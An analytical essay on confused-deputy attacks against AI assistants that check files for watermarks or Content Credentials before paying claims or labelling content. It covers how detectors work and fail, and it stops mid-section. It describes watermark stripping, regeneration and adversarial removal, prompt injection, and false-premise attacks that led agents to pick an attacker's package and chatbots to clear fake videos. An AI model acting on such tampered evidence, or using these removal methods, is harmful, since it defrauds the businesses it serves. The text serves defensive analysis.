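# Confused-Deputy Attacks on Multimodal Assistants That Verify Content and Act on the Result

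## The confused deputy and the assistant that checks before it acts

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. The term comes from a 1988 article on computer security. It has come back into use with AI assistants, because an assistant that can send messages, change records or move money has permissions that most of the people writing to it do not.

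Some of these assistants are multimodal (they take in images, video or audio as well as text) and check a file before they act on it. They use a verification tool, a program that reports where a file came from or whether someone generated or altered it. The tool may look for a watermark, an invisible signal embedded in the content, or read Content Credentials, signed metadata that record a file's origin and editing history. It may instead be a forensic detector, a classifier that looks for traces of generation or editing without relying on an embedded mark. Based on the result, the assistant labels a post, accepts a document or pays a claim. An attacker who can tamper with the signal in the file can therefore steer what the assistant does without giving it any instructions.

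### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from a story in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. It happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also set the compiler up to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler the operating system's "home files license," which let a program write to files in its own directory.

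The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. One user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system checked that the compiler's license allowed this and opened it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to update the list of forbidden files whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when first written and became wrong when the staff added the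 license. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy wrote the piece to argue for capabilities, tokens that combine the name of a resource with permission to use it. He blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license. The compiler was supposed to use the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it couldn't tell the operating system which authority to apply to each.

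Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, gave this condition its usual name, ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that has no key and opens by itself for anyone permitted to enter. When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to who is running the program. An AI assistant with a payment tool is often in the same position, because it has the same permission to pay whichever customer it is talking to. Miller and colleagues also point out that the compiler was entitled to all the access it used, but used it for the wrong purpose.

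A formal version appears in Gallo (2026), *Proof-of-Continuity*. Call an operation on a resource, such as writing to BILL, a privilege. There is a confused deputy when, for some user U, some deputy D and some privilege:

1. U does not hold the privilege;
2. D does hold it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. as a consequence of that request, D exercises the privilege.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same test for AI agents. In its example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, fetches the list.

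These conditions alone are too broad. They also cover a payment gateway that legitimately moves money between banks at the request of a customer who could not do so directly. Gallo therefore adds the concept of "authority to cause". A person may have the right to bring something about through others without having the right to do it directly. The gateway's customer has the right to cause the payment, whereas the Tymshare user had no right to cause anything to happen to BILL. (When the compiler writes its statistics, it acts for itself, so the user's rights are irrelevant.) Under the refined definition, a deputy is confused when it applies authority to a target specified by the request, for an act the requester had no right to cause.

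### From the file to the act

In an invented example, an online shop lets an AI assistant settle small claims. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches a photo of the damage. The assistant sends the photo to a provenance tool, reads the result, and then either pays the customer 60 dollars or passes the claim to a human reviewer, whose time costs the shop 4 dollars. If the reviewer catches every false claim, review saves the shop money only when more than one claim in fifteen is false (4 divided by 60).

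Now suppose the lamp is intact. The customer has an image generator draw a crack in it, strips out the generator's watermark and submits the result. The tool finds no watermark. The assistant takes this as a sign that the photo is genuine, puts the risk of fraud below one in fifteen, and pays.

Five links lead from the photo to the money, and different parties control them.

| Link | In the refund case | Who controls it | What the fraudster can touch |
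|---|---|---|---|
| File | The damage photo | The customer | Everything, including which photo to send |
| Signal | A watermark, credentials, or traces of generation | The maker of the generator or camera creates the first two; whoever handles the file can damage any of them | Can strip, damage or copy it, normally without holding the secret keys |
| Tool answer | "No watermark found" | The company that runs the tool | The input; the answer itself only if its route to the assistant is insecure |
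| Assistant's judgement | "Probably genuine" | The model's developer, and the shop through its instructions | The message and photo that the assistant also reads |
| Act | Paying 60 dollars | The shop, whose account it is | Nothing directly |

The fraudster has complete control at the top of the table and none at the bottom, where the authority is, so he has to work entirely through the links in between.

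The third row can include more than one party. *VOW* (2026), a scheme for checking watermarks in text, has a model owner who marks the output with a secret key, a detection service that uses the same key to answer queries, and an auditor who relies on the result. One company may fill the first two roles, and *VOW* assumes that the detection service may cheat because it can have an interest in the audit's outcome. A shop would usually be the auditor, relying on an answer that it has no key to check. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make the related point that an agent needs permission to use a tool and also receives content from it that the agent has no particular reason to trust. Systems that control only the permission leave that content unchecked.

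Better detection also cannot close the gap between the second link and the last. A provenance signal is evidence of how a file was made. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) distinguishes the production event, which is one generation call, rendering run or export, from the event the video depicts. If a customer photographs a neighbour's broken lamp, the photo is authentic, and a perfect tool will correctly pass it. Signals can also mislead when the tool works as designed. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) showed this with images whose valid credentials contradicted their watermarks.

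### Orders, errors and false evidence

In prompt injection, the best-known attack on AI assistants, the attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads. Siu and colleagues define the indirect form by two conditions: text from an unauthenticated source worked as an instruction that led to the act, and the act fails to serve the task that the user authorised. An agent meets both if, while summarising email, it obeys an instruction in a message to send all customer data to an outside address. An agent that follows a web recipe and sets the oven to 350°F meets only the first, because the act serves the user's task.

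A fraudster who props a card against the lamp with a written order to approve the claim is attempting prompt injection. Stripping a watermark is a different attack, because the photo contains no instructions for the assistant to obey or for a filter to catch. The second condition also fails, based on everything the assistant can see, because the shop set it up to pay claims that pass its check.

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measures a similar attack in a different setting and calls it a premise attack. A coding agent was asked to add a software package and offered two catalogue entries. In one, the publisher had inserted a false statement that the rival package was no longer in active development. The attacker could edit only that entry, gave no instructions, and never contacted the agent or its user. The agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 pairs. When the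 entry carried a valid digital signature, the attack still worked in 69 of 72, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as grounds for believing the claim, although the signature established only who had published the attacker's package. Across thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7 percent of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to near 100 percent.

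Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences closely and found none that separated the false sentence from ordinary marketing. Some of the defences search for an instruction, and the false sentence contains none. This finding applies only partly to the refund case, because their attacker writes persuasive prose and the fraudster tampers with a signal. But the agent that took a valid signature as support for an unrelated claim made much the same mistake as an assistant that takes "no watermark found" as proof that a lamp is broken.

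*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) extends prompt injection beyond planted instructions to attacks that assert false facts. In one, a user asks an agent to find the client who made the largest payment and send that client a rebate, and planted text states that the earlier data are corrupt and that the attacker is the highest payer. In another, the user asks for a transfer only if some condition holds. Defences that compare the act with the user's intent often fail there, because the transfer looks legitimate to an agent that accepts the false premise. These attacks closely resemble the refund fraud, but they still depend on planted text, which a defender can inspect.

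Prompt injection and the confused deputy overlap. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as one variety of confused deputy, in which untrusted content borrows a human user's authority. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) distinguish the classic problem, where the doubt is about whom the deputy serves, from injection, where it is about what that person intended. In the refund case, the assistant and I are both clear on these points. It works for the shop, and the shop wants to refund broken goods, but the assistant is mistaken about the lamp.

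A detector can make mistakes without an attacker. An honest customer's phone might sharpen the photo with an AI filter, and the tool might miss the edit. This is a false negative like the fraudster's, but the lamp did break and the shop owed the money. The tool might also wrongly flag an honest photo, so the shop would spend 4 dollars on a review it didn't need. Errors like these cost money or annoy people, but nobody has borrowed anybody's authority. The awkward case is a fraudster who submits a generated photo untouched and gets lucky when the tool misses its watermark. By Gallo's definition this is still a confused deputy, since none of his conditions concerns how much work the requester put in. Deliberately removing the watermark, however, makes the fraud repeatable.

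### Whether the term fits

One might hold that the refund case is fraud by false evidence, and that Hardy's term only makes it less clear. Hardy's compiler had a file name and a license, and it opened the file without checking anything or getting anything wrong. The refund assistant did check, and its decision followed sensibly from the evidence. When a bank clerk honours a skilfully forged cheque, people say that someone defrauded him, and it would be odd to add that he was confused about whose authority he was using.

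Louck and colleagues take roughly this view of their own attack, which they call "adjacent but distinct" because the agent acts for its own user, on a premise the attacker supplied. The formal literature also gives the objection some support. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe to be the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks, and they excluded code whose owner has expressly agreed to act on another party's behalf. A shop that tells its assistant to pay claims on the customer's evidence has arguably agreed to act on the customer's behalf. Gallo's *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) similarly separates deliberate grants of extra authority from the ordinary handling of requests, and his proof that confused deputies cannot arise covers only ordinary handling.

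The Tymshare user named a forbidden target, but the same two papers show that an attacker doesn't have to. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities block attacks in which the adversary explicitly designates the target for the deputy, but fail to block some in which the influence is implicit. Gallo revisits their examples and notes that the deputy may already hold the permission while the adversary controls a value, a control decision or some stored state that the deputy uses later. A verification result feeds such a control decision when an assistant makes a payment if the check passes.

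The remaining question is whether the customer had a right to cause the payment, which depends on how the shop framed its rule. If the rule is that customers with broken goods get refunds, the fraudster had no such right, the assistant paid because he asked, and the case fully meets the strict definition. If the rule is that customers whose photos pass the check get refunds, he satisfied it, and the assistant correctly followed a bad rule. Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* treats a similar situation, an over-generous translation of permissions from one system to another, as a policy error. Most shops would presumably say they meant the first rule, but they may have built an assistant that applies the second.

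Other cases only resemble Hardy's. Suppose an attacker adds a generator's watermark to a rival's genuine photograph, and a platform's assistant finds the mark and labels the picture as AI-made. If the attacker reported the picture to the platform, he sent a request, and the strict definition applies because he had no right to cause a false label. If he waited for a routine scan, he sent no request, so the third condition fails, though the damage is identical. Miller and colleagues' looser definition covers both cases, since it describes a deputy that someone has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. Much current usage covers both too. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) requires only that a less-privileged component cause a more-privileged one to misuse authority it legitimately holds. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sums up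 its version as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended," though that version assumes injected content.

A case where a buyer asks an assistant to check a seller's photo and then pay from the buyer's account is further from the classic confused deputy. The buyer holds the privilege and made the request, while the seller, who lacks the privilege, only supplied the picture. This is almost exactly the situation Louck and colleagues describe. An assistant that only tells its user a photo looks genuine is not a deputy in this sense, however wrong its answer is.

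A verification tool can also return a false answer. In June 2025, specialists in capability security debated a similar case from *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025), in which Alice asks a service run by Bob which of her files to update. Bob maliciously names the wrong one, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions. Karp thought this had the essence of Hardy's problem, since one party names the file and another writes it. Mike Stay first called it a type error but later came to see Alice as Bob's deputy. Gernot Heiser disagreed because Alice had trusted Bob with her data, which made Bob a "malicious trustee". Another participant thought it mattered that Alice had asked for the advice and could have checked it. They did not settle the question. Heiser's description fits a verification company that sells false answers much better than it fits the refund fraud, where the tool's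 operator is honest and the person who asked for the money also corrupted the answer.

One remaining difference from Hardy's case is that Tymshare's computer already held the information that would have prevented the loss, in access rules that did not let that user write to BILL. No permission table records whether a lamp broke in the post, so the shop has to find that out from evidence, much of which is whatever the tool returns.

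## What a verification tool's answer means

In the refund case, the tool returned "no watermark found". The weight this result deserves depends on the kind of tool. Most people who check a picture want to know whether it is AI-made, but only forensic detectors are designed to determine that in general. Watermarks and Content Credentials give information only about whether a particular company's software handled the file.

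### Watermark detectors

SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023, is a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. The image version, described in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a copy that looks the same but has small changes in its pixels. The decoder takes any image and returns a score, which is high when those changes seem to be present. The encoder runs after the generator has finished, so Google can use one watermark for all its image models. The decoder doesn't need the original image for comparison, so it can check a file from a stranger.

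In training, the encoder adds a mark to an image, and a program crops, compresses or recolours both the marked copy and an unmarked one. The decoder then has to tell them apart. Training also limits how different the marked copy may look, because a stronger mark would survive more handling but people would start to see it. This trade-off is worst for plain pictures such as logos and smooth gradients, and Gowal and colleagues note that an operator can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked. A picture from a generator that normally adds watermarks can therefore lack one even if nobody removed it.

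A raw score means little, so the detector compares it with the scores of two sets of calibration images, one set with the mark and one without. If each set contains n images, the calculation for a new image is:

ρ₀ = (1 + number of unmarked calibration images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

ρ₁ = (1 + number of marked calibration images that score at least as low) / (n + 1)

ρ₀ and ρ₁ are both p-values. A small ρ₀ means hardly any unmarked images score as high as the new image, which is a reason to reject the hypothesis that the new image is unmarked. A small ρ₁ means hardly any marked images score as low as the new image, which is a reason to reject the hypothesis that it is marked.

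Suppose each set contains 9,999 images and the operator chooses a cut-off of 0.001. The tool can answer "detected" if at most nine unmarked images score at least as high as the new one, and "not detected" if at most nine marked images score at least as low. If 40 unmarked images score at least as high and 25 marked images score at least as low, the p-values are 0.0041 and 0.0026. Both exceed the cut-off, so the tool rejects neither hypothesis and abstains. The cut-off limits both kinds of error to about one in a thousand but leaves some images without an answer.

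That limit holds only while new images resemble the calibration images. If a new phone sharpened its photos in a way that raised their scores, false positives would become more common until the operator recalibrated. Gowal and colleagues chose this method partly because an operator can adjust it without retraining the networks.

They also tested SynthID-O, a variant of the system that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 transformations that anyone might make with a phone or photo app, including rotations, compression, filters and text overlays. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector found the mark in 99.98 percent of the marked copies. With every transformation at its most severe strength, the rate was 99.72 percent overall and 98.06 percent for combinations of transformations. The best of seven rival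 models detected 90.62 percent at ordinary strengths and 83.37 percent at the most severe.

The 30 transformations represent ordinary changes to a picture, such as cropping it, adding a caption or sending it through a messaging app, made by people who aren't trying to remove the watermark. Someone who wants to remove it will look for whatever alteration works, and Gowal and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. The 99.98 percent detection rate therefore applies to ordinary changes, not deliberate removal. It is also for the external variant, and the detectors that the public uses may have different error rates.

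### Content Credentials

Content Credentials hold far more information than a watermark but are much easier to lose. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard saves a file, it writes a manifest, which can record which tool made the file, when, and with what edits. The manifest includes a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the content that no longer matches if someone changes the content. The tool then signs the manifest with a private key so that others can check who issued it.

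To check a file, a program looks for a manifest, verifies the signature, recomputes the hash and finds out who signed. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for a checking service that other programs can call, gives four possible states for a manifest:

- "Trusted" and "valid" both mean that the manifest passes the technical checks. Under the C2PA standard, a trusted manifest also has a signer whose certificate traces back to a recognised list.
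- "Invalid" means that a manifest exists but fails, and OpenAI warns developers not to treat it as reliable evidence.
- "Not present" means that the tool found no manifest.

A check can fail without anyone having cheated. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for checks in its Gemini assistant, lists several causes of an error message. An editing program may have changed the file without updating the record. The credentials may come from a product that isn't on the C2PA's list of conforming products, or from a version of the format older than 2.2. The app that wrote them may have had a bug.

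A missing manifest is even weaker evidence, because taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove it. A shop's own claim form might strip the manifest by compressing customers' photos before the tool receives them.

Credentials can also provide evidence that a photo is genuine, which a watermark for AI content cannot do. According to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026), the Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to attach credentials to pictures from its own camera app. A customer with such a phone could show that the damage photo came from a camera and that nobody had edited it since, but this would not prove that the lamp was his.

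Developers can easily misread the results from OpenAI's service. It returns the state of the manifest and an outcome, which is "detected" only if the manifest passes validation, names OpenAI as the issuer and records an act of AI generation. If another company's generator has attached valid credentials stating that it made the picture, the outcome is "not detected", although the issuer and state fields may still show whose manifest it is. An assistant that reads only the outcome will miss a signed statement that the picture is AI-made.

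For an image, the service returns separate results for the credentials and the SynthID watermark. It also gives no overall verdict, so the program that called it has to combine them. In OpenAI's sample response, the credentials are present and trusted while the watermark is "not detected".

### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector works without help from the company whose model made the picture. Developers typically train a classifier on images known to be real or generated, and it learns statistical differences between them. Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* describes a service of this kind, which the company offers to selected customers. A customer's program sends in an image, and machine-learning models analyse it for pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns and spectral anomalies (irregularities in its mix of coarse and fine detail). The service then returns their combined findings.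 It covers images from Google's models and other companies' models. Tarre lists preventing insurance fraud among its possible uses, which is close to the shop's problem with the lamp.

Such a detector has no key or signature to match, so its result is an estimate. The result also depends on how its developers distinguished generated pictures from retouched ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran five detection tools on 45 images, and the tools did not all agree on 35 of them. NewsGuard suspects that the tools have different thresholds for what counts as AI manipulation. It warns that labeling a lightly retouched photo as fully AI-generated gives people a false reason to dismiss real evidence.

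### Whose marks the public tools can read

Google announced on 7 October 2026 that anyone could now use its SynthID Detector, a website previously open only to a small group of testers (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

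People could already check files in Gemini, Google Search and the Chrome browser. The Free Press Journal's *Google Opens SynthID Detector To All* reports that these built-in checks receive more than a million requests a day. Gemini's watermark check recognises only content from Google's own tools, although other companies have adopted the same watermarking technology. OpenAI's checker, available as a public web page and as a service for developers, looks only for OpenAI's signals.

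| Tool | What it reads | Whose content it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | SynthID and Content Credentials | Google's watermarks only; credentials from any supported product |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow |
| OpenAI's checker | SynthID and Content Credentials | OpenAI only |
| Google Cloud's forensic service | Traces of generation | Google's and other companies' models, without needing a mark |

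An untouched picture from ChatGPT contains a SynthID watermark. The public SynthID Detector and OpenAI's checker should both find it, but Gemini's watermark check should not. Gemini and the SynthID Detector should find the watermark in a picture from Google's generator, but OpenAI's checker should not. An assistant that receives only "no SynthID watermark" can't interpret the result unless it knows which tool produced it.

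Many generators fall outside all three watermark checks. iAfrica's *Google Opens SynthID Detector Globally* notes that Google's list of participants omits Meta, xAI, Stability and Midjourney, as well as the open-weight models that people download and run themselves. Coverage is also incomplete within the participating companies. According to OpenAI's help page from November 2026, images that customers make through its API with some older models, including gpt-image-1.5, do not have the same coverage, and anything made before the company introduced its signals may have none.

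The shop could check a few claims, but usage limits might prevent it from checking all of them. Gemini allows about ten image checks in 24 hours. OpenAI's service for developers is free but limits how many requests a customer can make. Its programme for higher limits is open to newsrooms, researchers and similar users, but excludes commercial fraud prevention.

In Gemini, a language model also puts the detector's result into words, which can introduce further errors. The Intercept (2026) received conflicting answers about one doctored photograph, and Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini repeated the first file's result for a second file in the same chat.

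### How much "not detected" rules out

Google tells Gemini users that if the tool finds no SynthID watermark, "it means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI", though another company's system may have made it. Google also acknowledges on the same page that the tool may miss a watermark in content that has been altered many times. OpenAI is more careful with its own checker, telling developers to treat "not detected" as an absence of evidence, not as proof that a person made the content or that OpenAI's tools did not make it.

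To work out what the result does show, we need four quantities:

- p, the chance that the image is AI-made, before anyone runs the check;
- s, the share of AI-made images that have a mark the tool can read;
- d, the detection rate, or the chance that the tool finds a mark that is there;
- f, the false-positive rate, or the chance that the tool reports a mark on an image that is not AI-made.

If we ignore abstentions and the tiny chance of a false alarm on an unmarked AI image, Bayes' rule gives:

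P(AI | not detected) = p(1 − sd) / [p(1 − sd) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In this example, d = 0.9998 and f = 0.001 come from the test of SynthID-O, and p = 0.10 and s = 0.5 are invented. The test values may not hold for a deployed tool.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 damage photos sent to the shop, 1,000 are AI-made. Of these, 500 have a readable watermark, which the tool almost always finds, and the other 500 never had one. Of the 9,000 genuine photos, the tool wrongly flags nine and passes 8,991. It therefore returns "not detected" for about 9,491 photos, of which 500, or 5.3 percent, are AI-made.

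So the check has cut the risk from 10 percent to a little over 5 percent. A more accurate detector would hardly improve on this, because nearly all the AI-made photos that pass the check had no watermark to find. Even a perfect detector (d = 1) would leave the risk at about 5.3 percent. Wider use of watermarks would help much more. If s rose to 0.9, the risk would fall to about 1.1 percent.

*What's the harm?*, a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, covers 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers saw watermarks in 36 of them, or 32 percent. This share corresponds roughly to sd, because they could count only marks that somebody found. Fact-checkers chose which items to investigate, so the share for refund claims could easily be different. If sd is nevertheless set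 to 0.32 and p stays at 0.10, the risk after "not detected" is 7.0 percent.

Human review breaks even for the shop when one claim in fifteen, or 6.7 percent, is false. If every AI-made photo comes with a false claim and every genuine photo with a true one, the assistant should therefore pay at 5.3 percent and call in the reviewer at 7.0 percent. I doubt any shop knows p or s well enough to tell these cases apart.

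The value of s depends on what fraudsters do. The shop needs the share of watermarked images among the AI images that people send in with claims. This may be lower than the share among all AI images, because a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no watermark. If every fraudster did this, s would be zero and the risk after "not detected" would still be 10 percent. Stripping out a watermark, as the fraudster in the refund case did, has the same effect by lowering d.

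Google's sentence is more accurate if we apply it only to Google's own images. Gowal and colleagues say that Google watermarks all its AI-generated imagery, so s is close to 1. Suppose that 10 percent of the photos come from Google's models and the rest have no Google mark. With the same values of d and f, only about one "not detected" photo in 45,000 would be Google's. Google's wording is therefore nearly right after ordinary handling. It goes wrong for images too plain to mark, for very small edits and for deliberate removal of the mark. If an attacker could bring d down to one half, the figure would return to 5.3 percent. A person or an assistant can also misread "not made by Google AI" as "not AI", although Google's sentence doesn't suggest that.

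If the tool abstains on a fraction a₁ of AI-made images and a fraction a₀ of genuine ones, an "unsure" result multiplies the odds that the image is AI-made by a₁/a₀. When the two fractions are equal, the result carries no information about origin. Google gives "not enough details to watermark" and "likely too small an edit" as common reasons for an unclear result in Gemini, and a plain image might be hard to judge regardless of its origin. OpenAI's service reports the watermark only as "detected" or "not detected", so a borderline score must be reported as one or the other, and an assistant that receives "not detected" gets no indication that the score was close.

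### How much "detected" establishes

The corresponding formula for a positive result is:

P(AI | detected) = psd / [psd + (1 − p)f]

Among the shop's 10,000 photos, the tool flags about 500 that are AI-made and nine that are genuine, so a flagged photo is AI-made about 98 percent of the time. A positive result can therefore be very useful when people already have reason to be suspicious. In July 2026, a picture that seemed to show the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely online, and Snopes fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in it (eWeek, *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, 2026).

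The same result is much less reliable when very few of the images are AI-made. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 ordinary photos and only ten are AI-made, so that p = 0.001. Five of the ten have a watermark, and the tool finds all five. It also flags about ten of the 9,990 genuine photos. Only about 33 percent of the flagged photos are therefore AI-made, although the tool is exactly as accurate as before. The false-positive rate of 0.1 percent is the share of genuine photos that the tool flags, not the chance that a particular flag is wrong, which in this example is about two in three.

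Even a correct detection may not mean that the picture is a fabrication. A customer might photograph a lamp that really is broken, then brighten the picture with an AI editor that adds a watermark. The tool would correctly report the watermark, but the shop would still owe the refund. International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide* notes that Google's public detector can't distinguish a picture that AI made from a real one edited with AI. In June 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page that if the checker found either signal, OpenAI's tools had generated the image. By November, the company said only that its tools had "likely processed" the content, and that a signal did not show how much of it they had generated or edited.

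False positives became a public issue within two weeks of the SynthID Detector's launch. On 18 October, Bea (2026) wrote in the Engadget guide *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* that false positives should not occur. Three days later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation, and the tool's answer changed to "Unsure".

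These look like false positives, and Full Fact cautiously calls the images "apparently real". The evidence that they are real is largely the word of the people who posted them. A politician has a motive to deny using AI, and even an honest one could be mistaken if a member of staff retouched the picture with an AI tool and didn't mention it. Examining the picture by eye can't settle the matter, because the watermark is invisible and the detector that reads it is the one whose accuracy is in dispute. Even an original file from the camera would show only what the camera recorded, and somebody would still have to establish how the posted version was made from it.

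Five cases also do not give an error rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a detector would wrongly flag about five of every 5,000 genuine photos, so five mistakes would be unremarkable if people had checked thousands of pictures but alarming if they had checked a few dozen. The politicians' photos might also have shared a feature, such as a camera setting or compression by a social network, that raised their scores above those of typical unmarked images. The calibration set would then have represented them poorly. This is speculation, but the p-values would not account for that kind of failure.

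The change to "Unsure" does not show which side was right, because a stricter cut-off for "detected" would move some false positives to "Unsure" along with some images that really have the watermark. Google may have better evidence than outsiders. Gowal and colleagues describe combining watermarks with a database of fingerprints, compact numerical summaries of the images that a company's models have generated. If Google has kept such fingerprints for the relevant period, it could search them for the five pictures. A match would be strong evidence against a denial. Finding no match would support the politicians only to the extent that the database was complete, and would tell us little about a picture that a partner company's model had edited.

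## When the signal has been removed

In the refund case, the tool correctly reported "no watermark found", because the fraudster had stripped the mark. The assistant then mistakenly took the missing mark to mean that the content was authentic, and paid the refund.

Chatbots have made this kind of mistake even without a formal tool result to misread. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false news stories with OpenAI's video generator Sora and used a free online program to remove the moving logo Sora stamps on its videos. They asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. xAI's Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 95 percent of the 40 tests, ChatGPT in 92.5 percent and Gemini in 78 percent. With the logo in place, the rates were 30 percent, 7.5 percent and zero. Refusals to answer counted as failures, so these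 rates somewhat overstate how often the chatbots wrongly cleared a video. But all three vouched for a fake video of an airline employee throwing a passenger off a plane over a hat. Even the chatbot that most often said it couldn't detect AI content did so in only 13 percent of tests.

The missing signal here was a visible logo, and none of the chatbots had a detector for Sora's videos. The test therefore can't show how an assistant treats a detector's "not found". Gemini could still make the same mistake with a detector's result, since Google says it scans a video for the watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to compose a reply. Gemini recognised all five images from Google's own generator after the testers removed their visible marks, presumably because the invisible watermark was still there. *Google now lets users remove visible watermarks from Gemini creations* (Shivam, 2026) reported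 that Google made the visible marks optional in August 2026. Checks increasingly depend on the invisible watermark as a result.

### Why a tool finds nothing

A signal can be absent for four reasons, and they call for different conclusions.

| Cause | Example | What it implies about the photo | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never marked | An ordinary camera, or an image model running on a home computer | Little, unless most generators add marks | Look for other evidence |
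| Lost by accident | A messaging app discards the credentials | Nothing, if true and false claims lose them equally often | Ask for the original file |
| Removed on purpose | The fraudster strips the watermark | Probable bad faith, if anyone can show it happened | Send it to a person |
| Not checked | The daily quota has run out, or the service timed out | Nothing | Run the check again |

Most genuine photos fall into the first row, along with pictures from open-source models whose users have no reason to add a mark. Some kinds of picture are also hard to mark. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that nobody has a robust watermark for pure black-and-white images.

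Accidental loss mainly affects Content Credentials. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms may discard them when re-encoding an upload. In an early demonstration by IEEE Spectrum, a public checking site recognised an image from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 by its credentials, but found no evidence of AI in a screenshot of it. Watermarks survive such handling better. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark in the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell was still readable after the picture had been through screenshots and several platforms.

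Editing a picture with AI damages a watermark more than taking a screenshot does. Young and colleagues cite research in which edits by diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise, broke watermarks designed to survive ordinary distortion. Someone could therefore erase a watermark while only trying to improve a picture. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends such editing as a stress test for any signal embedded in content.

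The "not checked" row covers more than quotas and timeouts. Google limits files in Gemini to 100 MB and videos to under 90 seconds. Gemini also doesn't support credentials that some programs store on a server instead of in the file, so it can find nothing even when an intact record exists.

An assistant can also give a verdict without any sign that it ran a check. When The Intercept asked Gemini a second time to run SynthID on a doctored picture of an arrested activist, Gemini called the picture "an authentic photograph" and didn't mention SynthID. It also described the woman as stoic, although the picture showed her crying. A user couldn't tell whether Gemini had skipped the detector or had run it and dropped the result.

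A bare "not found" doesn't show which of these causes produced it. But some of the missing information is easy to supply. The program that ran the check can report whether it finished, and the shop can find out whether its own claim form strips metadata.

### How removal works

An attacker can remove credentials just by taking a screenshot, but to remove a watermark they have to change the picture enough to defeat the detector without spoiling the image. Gowal and colleagues list three tools that attackers use for this.

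An attacker can try to remove a watermark by regeneration, in which another generative model rebuilds the picture. The rebuilt version shows the same scene, but the faint pattern that carried the watermark may not survive. Another method is the adversarial example, a picture with small changes calculated to make a neural network give the wrong answer. These changes are easiest to calculate with access to the detector. An attacker without access can train a substitute and use it to calculate them, because changes that fool one network often fool another.

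A watermark's ability to survive ordinary handling is poor evidence that it will survive deliberate removal. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) trained a network to separate what a picture shows from the residue that carries the watermark, then discard the residue. The same setting worked on seven families of watermark, including some that could survive compression, resizing or blur.

Gowal and colleagues aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale, though they don't claim perfect security, and they specifically hardened SynthID against weak forms of regeneration. Attackers have an advantage because Google can update its decoder at any time but can't change the marks on pictures already in circulation, which numbered over ten billion images and video frames by the time of the paper. Attackers may also accept a visible loss of image quality that the maker of a watermark could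 not, since a shop, for example, expects damage photos to be a bit blurry.

### MarkNull and SynthID

In *MARKNULL* (August 2026), Cao, Li and colleagues tested watermark removal on SynthID itself. Their attack, MarkNull, assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the watermark's design and never queries the detector. The attacker needs only a public image model to rework a compressed representation of the picture.

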